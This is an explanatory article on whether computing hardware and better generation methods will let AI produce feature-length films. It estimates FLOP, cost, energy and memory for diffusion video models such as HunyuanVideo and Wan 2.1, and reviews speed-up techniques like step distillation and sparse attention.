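# Will computing hardware grow fast enough for AI to generate films and other long works?

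## What does a forecast of AI-generated films have to assume about hardware?

AI video generators turn a written prompt into video, now usually with sound. At the end of 2026, the leading ones make clips of 15 to 30 seconds. People have been forecasting for some years when such a program will make a whole feature film. Their forecasts rest on assumptions, stated or not, about how much computation a film takes and how fast computation gets cheaper as hardware improves.

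The blogger Scott Alexander posed one heavily traded version of the question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions. Under the title *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full ...*, traders bet on whether an AI will be able to generate a "high-quality movie to a prompt", such as "make me a 120 minute Star Trek / Star Wars crossover". The film should be "more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film". Viewers may be able to tell that no human made it, as long as it is pretty good, and the system can stay inside a laboratory as long as its existence is confirmed. In April 2026 traders gave this a 26% chance.

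The wording doesn't limit the film's cost or computing time, so a company could spend millions of dollars on one film and the answer would still be yes. The phrase "to a prompt" is vaguer. One trader asked what happens if a language model scripts and edits the film and uses video models only for footage. Another replied that any collection of models should count, provided that one person could make a film with 20 seconds of prompting, or a thousand films with 20,000 seconds. That is a trader's reading, not a ruling by Alexander, but it affects how much computation a forecast should assume. If nobody may ask for retakes, the system has to reject its own bad footage, and discarded footage takes as much computation to generate as footage that is kept. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, restated the question more strictly, requiring a film of at least 90 minutes, generated autonomously, by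 1 January 2028.

### How a video generator works

The usual design for an AI video generator is the diffusion transformer, a network that turns random noise into video over repeated passes. Several developers keep their designs secret, but Tencent's Hunyuan Foundation Model Team published the design of its model in *HunyuanVideo* (2024). The model has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and is still a good example, though it is two years old.

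Raw video is far too large for the main network, so a smaller network compresses it first. HunyuanVideo's compressor reduces every four frames to one and every block of 8 by 8 pixels to a single position that holds 16 numbers. The largest clips in the model's training data had 129 frames of 1280 by 720 pixels, a little over five seconds at the cinema's 24 frames a second. With three colour values per pixel, such a clip contains about 357 million numbers. After compression, it is a grid of 33 by 90 by 160 positions that hold 7.6 million numbers in total, roughly 47 times fewer. The main network then groups neighbouring positions into latent tokens, the units of compressed video it processes.

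To make a new clip, the program fills a grid of this shape with random noise. The network looks at the noisy tokens together with an encoded version of the prompt and predicts a velocity, meaning the direction in which each number should move to look more like real video. The program moves the numbers a little way and runs the network again:

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + v(x_t, t, \text{prompt}) \cdot \Delta t$$

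Here $x_t$ is the state of the grid, $v$ is the predicted velocity, and $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished video). Each round is one denoising step. Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?* compares the process to gradually clearing mist from around a standing figure. HunyuanVideo typically uses 50 steps, so the full network must process the entire clip at least 50 times before a decoder converts the result into pixels.

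In every pass, an operation called attention compares each token with all the others. This is how a face stays the same from the first frame to the last. It also makes computation grow faster than clip length, since a clip twice as long has twice as many tokens and four times as many pairs to compare. The Hunyuan team kept this full form of attention because it gave better results than treating space and time separately, but they found that it became the main bottleneck in training as sequences got longer.

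Computation is usually counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A FLOP count leaves out other hardware requirements, such as memory. Decoding a long, high-resolution video can need more memory than a single chip has, so the Hunyuan team decoded overlapping tiles and blended the seams.

All of the above describes a finished model at work, and the computation it takes is called inference compute. Somebody has to pay for it again with every clip. Training compute is what the developer spends once, beforehand, to build the model. In HunyuanVideo's case the program takes a real clip in compressed form ($x_1$), mixes it with noise ($x_0$) in some proportion,

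$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

and has the network predict the velocity that leads from the noise to the clip, which for this mixture is simply $x_1 - x_0$. It then adjusts the parameters to shrink the squared error, and repeats this over an enormous collection of material. The team began with billions of captioned images at low resolution, went on to short low-resolution videos, then longer ones, and only at the end trained on long videos at high resolution.

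A larger model may well produce better video, but it needs more training compute and more inference compute for each second of footage. The Hunyuan team say they considered both when they chose 13 billion parameters. For films, training compute mostly affects whether any system can make one, and inference compute mostly affects how much each one costs.

### Enough hardware for what?

People who say that there will, or won't, be "enough" hardware for AI films can mean quite different things.

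In the least demanding sense, enough hardware means enough to make one film at any price, and Alexander's 2028 question requires no more than this. A developer with a large stock of chips could use thousands of them on a single production, generate far more footage than it needs and keep the best. If no such film appears, a worldwide shortage of hardware is an unlikely reason. More likely, the developer preferred to use its chips for something else, or no amount of computation would have made the model good enough.

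Having enough hardware to make a film cheaply is a much harder test. A related Manifold market, *In 2030, which of the following prompts will an AI be able ...*, requires a system that is open to the public and affordable, which it defines as "Roughly, less than $100 per movie". Its creator said in a comment that he might lower this to about $50, because he might have to pay for the test films himself. The AI may write a script first and then film it. For a two-hour film, $100 comes to 1.4 cents per second of finished footage. Google's newest video model costs 7 cents a second at 720p, according to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026), so two hours would cost $504 even if every clip came out right the first time. Rejected clips can add much more. *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own*, a hobbyist's post on the forum LessWrong,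 priced a 2026 attempt at $645 for the footage in the final cut and $5,146 with the rejected clips included.

A forecast also has to consider whether there is enough hardware to serve millions of viewers, which depends heavily on whether they all watch the same film. An AI film streamed to a million people has to be generated only once. If a million people each order their own film, the computation is a million times larger, and at Google's list price the bill rises from $504 to $504 million. *Scientific American* called the costs "staggering" if every Disney+ subscriber requested AI television with near-term technology. *Why Video Gen Is an Infra Problem* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between a demonstration, which needs only one impressive output, and a service, which has to deliver long videos repeatedly, quickly and within realistic limits on memory and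 money. A yes on the 2028 question would therefore be weak evidence that personal films on demand were close.

### The four quantities

Whichever meaning a forecaster has in mind, the sum behind the date has the same form:

$$\text{films} = \frac{\text{money} \times \text{computation per dollar} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{computation needed per film}}$$

The computation needed is the number of FLOP it would take to make a film of the required length and quality with the methods of some fixed year. This includes the computation for rejected footage, and should also include that for the language models that write the script and check the results, which forecasters easily forget.

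Computation per dollar, or price-performance, is what the hardware industry delivers: how many FLOP a dollar buys.

Spending is a choice and can jump overnight, unlike the chips it buys. For a single showpiece film, the budget is whatever the developer will pay. In the 2030 market it is fixed at $100, so all the progress has to come from something other than spending. For a mass service, the budget depends on what viewers or advertisers will pay, and it is also limited by how many chips have been made.

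Algorithmic efficiency measures how much computation better methods save. It starts at 1 in the chosen year and reaches 2 when the same film takes half the computation. As a small example, the Hunyuan team's model originally ran twice at every denoising step, once with the prompt and once without, because comparing the two outputs improves the picture. The team trained a copy to produce the combined output in a single run, which made generation about 1.9 times faster on the same chips. Forecasters can easily count such gains twice by estimating the computation needed with the newest methods and then applying past savings on top.

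Because the quantities multiply, the effect of a slowdown in one depends on how fast the others improve. As an invented example, suppose films cost 32 times too much to generate, a gap of five doublings. If price-performance doubles every two years and nothing else improves, the gap closes in ten years. If better methods also halve the computation every year, it closes in three years and four months. If price-performance doubles only every four years, the gap takes twenty years to close without better methods and four years with them. So when methods improve quickly, even a large error in the hardware forecast changes the predicted date only slightly.

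The calculation assumes that computation is the limiting factor. It does not show whether a model given this much computation would produce a film that anyone wants to watch.

### Where video models stand in late 2026

The figure to watch is native clip length, the longest video a model can produce in one generation, without joining clips. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, doubled its native clip length from 15 to 30 seconds in July, according to its announcement *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). The Chinese video platform Kuaishou reached 15 seconds in February, according to its press release *Kling AI Launches 3.0 Model* (2026). Its video brand, Kling AI (2026), dates generation in true 4K to 23 April. The figures below for Google's newest model come from Mediasat, and those for the model of Black Forest Labs, a smaller developer, come from The Decoder's *Black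 Forest Labs makes FLUX 3 Video generally available*.

| Model | Date (2026) | Longest single generation | Resolution | Sound | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | July | 30 seconds | not stated in the announcement | made jointly with the picture | ByteDance |
| FLUX 3 Video | August | 20 seconds | HD and Full HD | dialogue, effects, ambient noise | The Decoder |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | November | 15 seconds | 360p or 720p, with upscaling to 1080p or 4K | dialogue with lip-sync | Mediasat |
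| Kling 3.0 | February | 15 seconds | up to 4K | speech in several languages | Kuaishou, Kling AI |

Google's previous version, released in late August, was limited to 10 seconds, according to the company's documentation page *Gemini Omni Flash*. Limits have risen by half or more within months. OpenAI is missing from the table. Its Sora model set off the first wave of interest in the field, but traders on Manifold date Sora's shutdown to 24 March 2026, and DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* describes the company as retreating from video.

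A video model advertised as 4K may generate 4K frames directly, or it may generate 720p frames and enlarge them afterwards. Generating 4K directly takes far more computation, because a 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame. A forecaster who relies on the "4K" on a product page without checking which method the model uses could misjudge the computation severalfold.

A two-hour film lasts 7,200 seconds, which is 240 clips at ByteDance's limit and 480 at Google's. Ordinary films also consist of short shots, but the same people, rooms and voices have to carry over from one clip to the next. To help with this, developers let users extend a clip by having the model continue it. ByteDance claims that repeated extension yields consistent videos of several minutes, although its product page, *Seedance 2.5*, offers only two extensions, which would bring a 30-second clip to a minute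 and a half. These descriptions come from the sellers, not from independent tests. ByteDance admits to weaknesses in complex motion and scenes in which several characters interact, and Google in fast sports action, rapid script changes and complex physics.

### Three views of what decides the date

Some people expect hardware to be good enough for films soon, because computing usually gets cheaper and newer methods use less of it. Tianwei Yin, who co-developed a generator that works frame by frame, told Scientific American that hour-long videos could come soon after five-minute ones. Cristóbal Valenzuela, who runs the video company Runway, has said that 60 or 90 minutes of video with a consistent story "will be soon".

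Others expect computing power to grow more slowly, because spending on chips cannot keep multiplying and factories, power supplies and fast memory take years to build. They think AI films will come, but later than they would if the trend of the past few years continued.

A third group doubts that hardware is the main obstacle. One trading account on Manifold, apparently run by an AI, argued that going from a good one-minute clip to a two-hour film is "not a scaling problem", because plot, character, direction and acting require a different kind of ability. The hobbyist on LessWrong complained about the price of video, but also about language models that got the length of scenes wrong, failed to retain corrections, and had trouble coordinating twelve models from five companies.

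## How much computation does generated video take, and how does it grow with length?

Anyone can calculate by hand how much computation a film needs if the developer has published the model's design. Tencent has published the design of HunyuanVideo, whose five-second 720p clips serve as the example here. Later methods generate a similar clip with fewer FLOP, but mostly by cutting down on the operations counted below, so this section starts with the older, simpler case.

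### The cost of one clip

For a clip of $n$ tokens, one run of the network takes roughly

$$2Nn + 4Ldn^2$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $L$ is the number of layers (the successive stages of the network), and $d$ is the width (how many numbers describe each token inside the network).

The term $2Nn$ covers the work the network does on each token separately. For each token, the network uses every parameter once, in one multiplication and one addition, so doubling the number of tokens doubles this work.

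The term $4Ldn^2$ is the computation for attention. For each pair of tokens, a layer multiplies two lists of $d$ numbers element by element and adds up the products, which takes $2d$ FLOP and gives a score for how much the second token matters to the first. Mixing the second token's content into the first, in proportion to the score, takes another $2d$ FLOP. Each of the $L$ layers does this for $n^2$ pairs.

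Besides its 13 billion parameters, the model has 60 layers and a width of 3,072, according to *HunyuanVideo*. The network groups the 33 by 90 by 160 positions of the compressed clip in blocks of two by two within each frame. That makes 3,600 tokens per compressed frame and 118,800 in all. So for one denoising step:

$$2Nn = 2 \times (13\times10^{9}) \times 118{,}800 \approx 3.1\times10^{15}$$

$$4Ldn^2 = 4 \times 60 \times 3072 \times 118{,}800^2 \approx 1.04\times10^{16}$$

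The sum is about $1.35\times10^{16}$ FLOP, so 50 steps take about $6.7\times10^{17}$ FLOP. This figure is for the faster version of the model, which runs once per step. The original would need twice as much. Encoding the prompt and decoding the finished video add comparatively little.

*Sparse VideoGen* (2025) reports an independent count of $6.1\times10^{17}$ FLOP for the same clip, so the simple formula's estimate is about 10% too high. The linear term, $2Nn$, is too large because $N$ includes parameters that process only the prompt's text, which HunyuanVideo keeps separate in its first 20 layers. Replacing $2Nn$ with $24Ld^2n$, which counts only the operations each layer applies to video tokens, lowers the total to $6.0\times10^{17}$ FLOP, within 2% of the published count.

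The squared term overtakes the linear one when $n = N/(2Ld)$, which is about 35,000 tokens, or a second and a half of video. (With the corrected linear term, this happens after about 0.7 seconds.) At five seconds, attention accounts for more than three quarters of the FLOP, and *Sparse VideoGen* measured it at over 80% of the running time. For longer videos, a forecaster can mostly ignore the linear term.

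In some models, the squared term overtakes the linear one only at longer video lengths. *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) gives timings for a successor model at 720p: 2.01 seconds per denoising step for 121 frames and 5.51 seconds for 241 frames. Doubling the length multiplied the time by 2.7, compared with 2 for purely linear growth and 4 for purely quadratic growth. If the time is the sum of a linear part and a squared part, the squared part made up around 40% of the shorter run and 55% of the longer one. Two measurements are just enough to calculate these shares, so they can't test the formula itself.

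### Measured time and energy

*Video Killed the Energy Budget* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2025) tested a similar formula by running the smaller version of Wan 2.1, an open model, on a single Nvidia H100 and varying one setting at a time. Generation time grew in proportion to the number of denoising steps, and the formula was off by 2% on average. Time grew quadratically with length between 4 and 100 frames, where the formula's average error was 10.5%. It also grew quadratically with resolution between 256 by 256 and 3520 by 1980 pixels, where the error was 14%.

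The H100 delivered 45.6% of its theoretical peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. This estimate comes from the same runs used to test the curve, so the test supports the curve's shape more than its height. At that efficiency, one H100 should take about 25 minutes to generate a HunyuanVideo clip and should use about 290 watt-hours (Wh) at its maximum power of 700 watts.

Published measurements are somewhat higher:

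| Model | Resolution | Frames | Chip | Time | Energy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo | 720p | 128 (5.3 s) | H100 | 2,253 s | not measured | *Sparse VideoGen* |
| HunyuanVideo | 720p | 129 (5.4 s) | B200 | not given | 322 Wh, chips only | Chung and colleagues |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion parameters | 720p | 81 (5.4 s) | H100 | 1,875 s | 415 Wh | Delavande and colleagues |
| Wan 2.1, 1.3 billion | 720p | 81 (5.4 s) | H100 | 410 s | 91 Wh | Delavande and colleagues |
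| CogVideoX, 5 billion | 480 × 720 | 49 (6.1 s) | H100 | 124 s | 25 Wh | Delavande and colleagues |
| LTX-Video | 512 × 704 | 121 (5.0 s) | H100 | 9.7 s | 3.7 Wh | Delavande and colleagues |
| AnimateDiff | 512 × 512 | 16 (1.6 s) | H100 | 0.7 s | 0.14 Wh | Delavande and colleagues |

The figure for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, comes from *Where Do the Joules Go?* by Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), who looked for the lowest-energy way to run each model. They cite estimates that AI chips account for only 50 to 70% of a data centre's power, so the data centre's total energy use for that clip would be about 460 to 640 Wh. When they compared the two generations of chip at equal time limits, the B200 used less energy for video in 11 of 14 comparisons, but the median saving was just 4%.

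Published timings for a HunyuanVideo clip range from under half an hour to about an hour. *Radial Attention* (2025) lists 1,649 seconds for a slightly shorter clip of 117 frames, compared with 2,253 seconds in the table. On the A100, the H100's predecessor, the clip takes almost an hour. In *Sparse Attention for Video Generation Acceleration via Growing Sparsity and Reduced Search* (2026), ordinary runs of HunyuanVideo and the large Wan 2.1 took between 51 and 62 minutes. A forecast that relies on a single published timing could therefore be off by a factor of two, even for the same model.

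Energy use varies far more between models. The large version of Wan 2.1 used nearly 3,000 times as much energy as AnimateDiff, which made a much shorter and smaller clip in 4 denoising steps instead of 50. An energy figure for "an AI video" therefore means little without the model and its settings.

Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026), funded by the BBC, Netflix, Sky and Spotify, examines this problem. Carbon Trust's *New report explores path to better understand and manage AI video emissions* gives the main result: a 5.4-second clip at 720p from one particular model causes emissions equivalent to about 50 to 100 grams of CO₂ on the US grid, including a share from building the hardware and training the model. Even if all of these emissions came from electricity, the clip would use only about 135 to 270 Wh, at a rough US average of 370 grams per kilowatt-hour.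 That is below the measurements for the two large models in the table, but of the same order of magnitude. Carbon Trust stresses that the result depends heavily on the model and settings.

Hindustan Times' *1980s AI photo trend* reports a higher figure from the United Nations University, which says a complex AI video uses as much electricity as a 10-watt bulb burning for 42 hours, or 420 Wh. This is so close to the 415 Wh for the large Wan 2.1 that it may well come from the same measurement, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

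All of these measurements are for open models. Closed models such as Seedance and Kling may need much more or much less computation per clip.

### From a clip to a film

A 100-minute film has 144,000 frames at 24 frames a second. The way to make it with HunyuanVideo that takes the least computation is to generate 1,200 five-second clips and join them, which takes $8.1\times10^{20}$ FLOP. Attention then covers only one clip at a time, so the network can't match a face to how it looked ten seconds earlier.

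At the other extreme, the network could generate the whole film in a single pass with full attention. It would process 130 million tokens at once and compare each with all the others, in every layer and at each of the 50 steps. This would take $6.2\times10^{23}$ FLOP, about 760 times as much as the joined clips. Nobody has a model that can do this, but the figure is a useful upper bound for these methods because every frame can influence every other frame.

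Many pass lengths are possible between these extremes. Once attention dominates, doubling the length of each pass quadruples the computation it takes and halves the number of passes, so the film takes twice as much computation. The table gives a low and a high estimate for each length. The low estimate uses the 45.6% efficiency that Delavande and colleagues found, and the high one uses the 27% implied by the figures in *Sparse VideoGen*. The last column assumes that renting an H100 costs $3 an hour, an illustrative round number. At $2, all the costs would be a third lower.

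| Length of each pass | Passes | Total FLOP | H100-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1,200 | $8.1\times10^{20}$ | 500 to 830 | $1,500 to $2,500 |
| 30 seconds | 200 | $3.3\times10^{21}$ | 2,000 to 3,400 | $6,100 to $10,100 |
| 5 minutes | 20 | $3.1\times10^{22}$ | 19,000 to 32,000 | $58,000 to $96,000 |
| 100 minutes | 1 | $6.2\times10^{23}$ | 380,000 to 630,000 | $1.1 to $1.9 million |

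For comparison, training GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, took about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP according to outside estimates, since OpenAI didn't publish a number. The single-pass film would take 3% of that. A company that could afford to train GPT-4 could therefore also have afforded the computation for about thirty feature films, even by the most wasteful method in the table.

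Films consist of scenes, so they don't need the most wasteful method. Five minutes is long enough for most scenes, and at that length the computation costs less than $100,000. Even with a hundred takes for every one kept, the film made from five-second clips would cost no more than about $250,000. A large company therefore already has enough hardware for a single showpiece film. A hardware slowdown would delay such a film only if it needed a much larger model or if training were the obstacle.

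Full attention over whole films is feasible for generating one film, but much less so for training a model. A model that handles film-length sequences would presumably have to be trained on some, and a training pass takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary run, because the program also has to calculate how to adjust the parameters. For one film in full attention, this comes to $3.7\times10^{22}$ FLOP. Going through a thousand films once would take $3.7\times10^{25}$ FLOP, almost twice the estimated training computation for GPT-4, and a thousand films is a tiny training set by the standards of the field.

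Even in the cheapest row, a film costs 15 to 25 times the $100 goal, before any retakes. At Google's list price, the same 100 minutes would cost $420, well below the cost of running HunyuanVideo. Either Google needs much less computation per second of video than the 2024 design did, or it has cheaper chips, or it sells at a loss.

### Resolution and frame rate

Resolution affects the cost in the same way as length, because more pixels mean more tokens. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame, which makes attention 5 times as expensive. For a 4K frame, with its nine times as many pixels, the factor is 81. The totals for HunyuanVideo's design, if it could run at these sizes, are:

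| Format | One five-second clip | 100 minutes, joined clips | 100 minutes, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720p, 24 frames/s | $6.7\times10^{17}$ | $8.1\times10^{20}$ | $6.2\times10^{23}$ |
| 720p, 48 frames/s | $2.4\times10^{18}$ | $2.9\times10^{21}$ | $2.5\times10^{24}$ |
| 1080p, 24 frames/s | $3.0\times10^{18}$ | $3.6\times10^{21}$ | $3.1\times10^{24}$ |
| 4K, 24 frames/s | $4.4\times10^{19}$ | $5.2\times10^{22}$ | $5.0\times10^{25}$ |

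Generating the film in a single pass at 4K takes two and a half times the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and costs $90 million to $155 million at the rent assumed above. Generating it as joined clips would cost $100,000 to $160,000, compared with a few thousand dollars at 720p. These costs make it attractive to generate the video at 720p and enlarge it afterwards.

Measured energy use agrees reasonably well with these factors. Chung and colleagues found that the large Wan 2.1 used 80 Wh at 480 by 832 pixels, about a quarter of what HunyuanVideo used at 720p. Delavande and colleagues measured 360 Wh for Wan 2.1 at 720p, counting the chip alone. That is 4.5 times as much as at the lower resolution, for 2.3 times as many pixels. Purely quadratic growth would have made it 5.3 times as much. The two teams used different chips and software, so the agreement may be partly luck.

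A higher frame rate can take less computation than the table shows if the clips are also shortened. Going from 24 to 48 frames a second doubles the number of tokens in a five-second clip, which then takes about 3.5 times as much computation to generate. If the developer also halves the clip length to two and a half seconds, the number of tokens per clip stays roughly the same and the film takes only twice as much computation, but each clip covers half as much of the story.

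### Memory

With long video, a chip can run out of room for the numbers it works with long before the arithmetic becomes unaffordable.

The problem is most obvious in causal generation, where a model produces the film in order and each new piece attends to the earlier ones. The earlier footage no longer changes, so processing it again every time would be a waste. Instead the model stores two lists of $d$ numbers for each old token in each layer: a key, which it uses for scoring, and a value, which holds the content. Engineers call this store the KV cache. At two bytes per number, its size per token is

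$$2 \times L \times d \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 2 \times 60 \times 3072 \times 2 \approx 0.74 \text{ megabytes}.$$

For each second of 720p video, a causal model with the same dimensions as HunyuanVideo, which is not itself causal, would generate 21,600 tokens and add 16 gigabytes to its cache. A 100-minute film would need a 96-terabyte cache. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the cache would take about 1,200 of them, with no space left for the model.

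Existing causal models need many gigabytes of cache for even short videos. *ReelCache* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that LingBot, a model with 13.6 billion parameters, needs 17 gigabytes of cache per second of 720p video. At that rate, 59 seconds of video would fill a terabyte of ordinary server memory. *Quant VideoGen* (2026) reports that LongCat-Video, another open model, needs about 34 gigabytes for five seconds of 480p video, more than the 27 gigabytes its parameters take up.

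A single pass over the whole film needs less memory than causal generation, because the network works through its layers one after another and can discard one layer's keys and values before starting the next. One layer's keys and values take up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on about 20 H100s, and the pass needs some additional memory for working space. Causal generation has to store the keys and values for all 60 layers, but it takes less computation because each token attends only to earlier ones, which halves the number of pairs.

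The cache also doesn't shrink when the amount of arithmetic does. If a developer cuts denoising steps from 50 to 4, the FLOP fall by a factor of twelve, but the cache stays the same size. *Partition the Support, Reconstruct the Residual* (Taghavi, Langari and Pandey, 2026) reports that sparse attention, which skips the less important comparisons, made generation 1.48 to 2.61 times faster in tests. But skipping a comparison doesn't by itself remove a token from memory. So as methods improve, memory becomes a larger part of the problem. Memory matters most for personal films on demand, because each viewer's film needs its own cache.

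Bandwidth rarely limits video generation when the cache fits in the chip's own memory. Each key and value that the chip reads serves all 3,600 tokens of a new compressed frame, and Delavande and colleagues calculated that a few hundred tokens are enough to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy. If the cache doesn't fit, the chip has to fetch it over much slower connections, and bandwidth becomes the limit. Wang and colleagues found that CausVid, a small causal model, needs a cache of 51.8 gigabytes for 30 seconds of video. Moving it onto the chip took 2.46 seconds from the server's ordinary memory and 11.23 seconds from a solid-state drive, compared with 3.64 seconds to generate the next piece of video once the cache was in place.

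At those speeds, reading a whole film's 96-terabyte cache through one connection would take an hour and a quarter from ordinary memory and almost six hours from the drive. The chip couldn't hold all that data, so it would have to read it all again at every denoising step. In practice, the developer would have to spread the cache over a great many chips.

Developers can also delete the cache and recompute it when they need it, which saves memory but takes more computation. When Wang and colleagues tried this with four models, rebuilding the cache made the next piece of video take 1.7 to 2.9 times as long to generate with five seconds of earlier video, and 10 to 18 times as long with a minute of it. Compression helps more. Their own system makes stored caches more than ten times smaller with little loss of quality, though a film's cache would still take up several terabytes.

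Many causal models instead keep only the most recent frames. *Quant VideoGen* reports that one version of Wan attends only to the latest 21 compressed frames by default, and that Tencent's HY-WorldPlay keeps 20. These windows are short mainly because memory is limited, and they can make drift worse. In a feature film of 36,000 compressed frames, if a character leaves the room for a minute, the model has no record of her when she returns, unless somebody supplies a reference picture.

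## How far can better methods cut the computation?

HunyuanVideo runs its network 50 times for each clip, compares every token with every other token in each run, and uses 3,600 tokens for each compressed frame. Since 2024, researchers have found ways to reduce the number of runs, comparisons and tokens, and to generate video piece by piece instead of all at once. Combining these methods made generation about 200 times faster on one model. But developers can make most of these savings only once, and generating piece by piece causes drift, a build-up of errors as the video gets longer.

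### Fewer denoising steps

A diffusion model needs many steps because the network's predicted direction changes along the way, so a single large step would end up in the wrong place. Step distillation trains a copy of the model, the student, to jump straight to where the original, the teacher, arrives after many small steps. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version in which the student learns to cover two of the teacher's steps in one. The student then becomes the teacher for a new student, and each round halves the number of steps. *USV* (2025) points out that each remaining step still takes about as much computation as before.

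*DisCa* (2026) gives timings and scores for HunyuanVideo with different numbers of steps. The scores come from VBench, a widely used set of automatic tests that separately rate how well a video matches the prompt and how good its picture and motion are.

| Version of HunyuanVideo | Runs of the network | Time | Match with prompt | Picture and motion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 50 steps with two runs each | 100 | 1,155 s | 73.5 | 81.5 | 79.9 |
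| 50 steps with one run each | 50 | 581 s | 66.7 | 80.6 | 77.9 |
| New distillation method, 20 steps | 20 | 232 s | 70.4 | 81.8 | 79.5 |
| New distillation method, 10 steps | 10 | 119 s | 68.2 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Older distillation method, 10 steps | 10 | 119 s | 60.9 | 80.6 | 76.7 |

With the new method, generating a video in ten steps was almost ten times faster and lowered the total score by 1.2 points. Picture quality stayed about the same, but the videos matched their prompts less well. The older method lost more than twice as many points on the prompt score at the same speed, so part of the loss comes from imperfect distillation rather than the small number of steps. The table also shows that the Hunyuan team's single-run version matches prompts less well than the new ten-step version.

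Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) went further in *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency*. They distilled models of up to 14 billion parameters to run in one to four steps, which made denoising five-second clips 15 to 50 times faster. They also found that models distilled by rival methods tend to produce much the same video each time they get the same prompt, a problem their own method reduces. This lack of variety hardly affects average quality scores, but it would matter for films because a second take is useful only if it differs from the first.

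Developers don't always cut the number of steps as far as they could. *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.6 Technical Report* (2026) reduces it from 50 to eight, and ends the distillation after 600 rounds of training because quality declined after that.

### Fewer comparisons

Attention takes up most of the time needed to generate long clips, so skipping the least important comparisons can save a lot of computation. *SpargeAttention2* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. It groups the tokens into blocks, averages the tokens in each block and compares the averages, which takes little computation. It then does the full comparison only for the roughly 5% of block pairs that look most important.

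They tested this at 720p on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers. Attention took 157 seconds per clip instead of 2,550, a 16-fold speed-up. But the whole clip took 650 seconds instead of 3,043, only a 4.7-fold speed-up, because the other work still took 493 seconds. Even if attention took no time, the whole clip would be only 6.2 times faster. Of six automatic quality scores, three rose slightly and three fell slightly.

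To get this result, the team had to retrain the model to match the original's predictions with full attention. Without retraining, the score for image quality fell from 68.4 to 62.2. Newer methods lose less quality when the model isn't retrained. *ESTRA* (2026) approximates the skipped comparisons by using one representative for each group of similar tokens. With 5% of the comparisons done exactly, it reports making the large Wan 2.1 3.26 times faster and HunyuanVideo 4.71 times faster. Cutting the exact comparisons to 1% raised the best speed-up only to 5.39 times. Sparse attention by itself offers less to developers who accept almost no loss. *LoSA* (2026) keeps 99% of the total attention weight and makes the small Wan 2.1 just 1.36 times faster.

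If the share of comparisons stays fixed, the computation for sparse attention still grows with the square of the length. Generating a 100-minute film in one pass with HunyuanVideo's design would take about $3.1\times10^{22}$ FLOP with 5% of the comparisons, the same as generating it in five-minute passes with full attention. This assumes that 5% is enough for a film, but the tests used clips of only a few seconds.

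### Fewer tokens

Stronger compression lowers both terms of the computation formula. With an eighth of the tokens, the work on individual tokens falls by a factor of 8 and the work on attention by a factor of 64. But the main network is trained on one compressed format, and switching to another normally means retraining it, which takes a lot of computation.

*GRACE* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by keeping the old compressor. It gives that compressor a smaller version of the video with fewer frames, producing a rough version in the format the main network already uses, and trains a second compressor to add the missing detail. The main network then needs only light retraining. When the large Wan 2.1 model generated video from a still image, this method reduced the number of tokens almost eightfold. Generating an 81-frame clip was 11.1 times as fast at 480p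 and 15.5 times as fast at 736p, with VBench scores as good as before.

The GRACE compressor reproduces real videos less exactly than the best available compressors. That didn't hurt the VBench scores, but lost detail might be more visible on a cinema screen. Stronger compression would also shrink the cache for a whole film from the calculated 96 terabytes to about 12.

### Combining the savings

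The speed-ups from different methods don't simply multiply. In the SpargeAttention2 test, attention took 2,550 seconds and everything else took 493. With an eighth of the tokens, these times would ideally fall to about 40 and 62 seconds. Speeding up attention 16 times would then make generating the whole clip only 1.6 times faster, compared with 4.7 times at the original number of tokens.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *TurboDiffusion*, combined several methods and measured the total speedup. They reduced the runs of the network from 100 to 3, skipped 90% of attention, and stored numbers in 8 bits so that the chip could process them faster. Generating a five-second 720p clip with the large Wan 2.1 model took 24 seconds on one RTX 5090, down from 4,767, a 199-fold speedup. The cut in runs accounts for a factor of 33, and everything else accounts for the remaining factor of 6.

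A forecaster should use a lower number, for several reasons:

- The timings leave out encoding the prompt and decoding the finished video.
- The team recommends four steps for consistently good quality, which would lower the speed-up to about 150.
- The baseline was slow. *SpargeAttention2* lists 3,043 seconds for the same model, resolution and type of card, and with that baseline the speed-up would be 127.
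- The evidence for quality consists of sample frames next to the original's, not scores.

The original Wan 2.1 also runs twice per step, whereas the HunyuanVideo estimates in the previous section were already based on one run. Compared with a model that runs once per step, TurboDiffusion cuts the computation by a factor of about 100 with three steps or 75 with four.

The estimate for a 100-minute film made from five-second clips was $1,500 to $2,500, but if the same methods sped up HunyuanVideo as much, the footage would cost about $15 to $35. The cost would probably be somewhat higher, since the team found a smaller speed-up on the H100 than on the RTX 5090. Even so, it might fit within the $100 limit of the 2030 market, with room for a few takes of each shot.

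### Generating video piece by piece

Everything so far applies to models that generate a whole clip at once. Tianwei Yin told Scientific American that causal generation limits the computation at each step to "a much smaller portion instead of the full thing". If each new piece attends only to a fixed number of earlier frames, the computation per second of video stays constant, so a film twice as long needs only twice as much.

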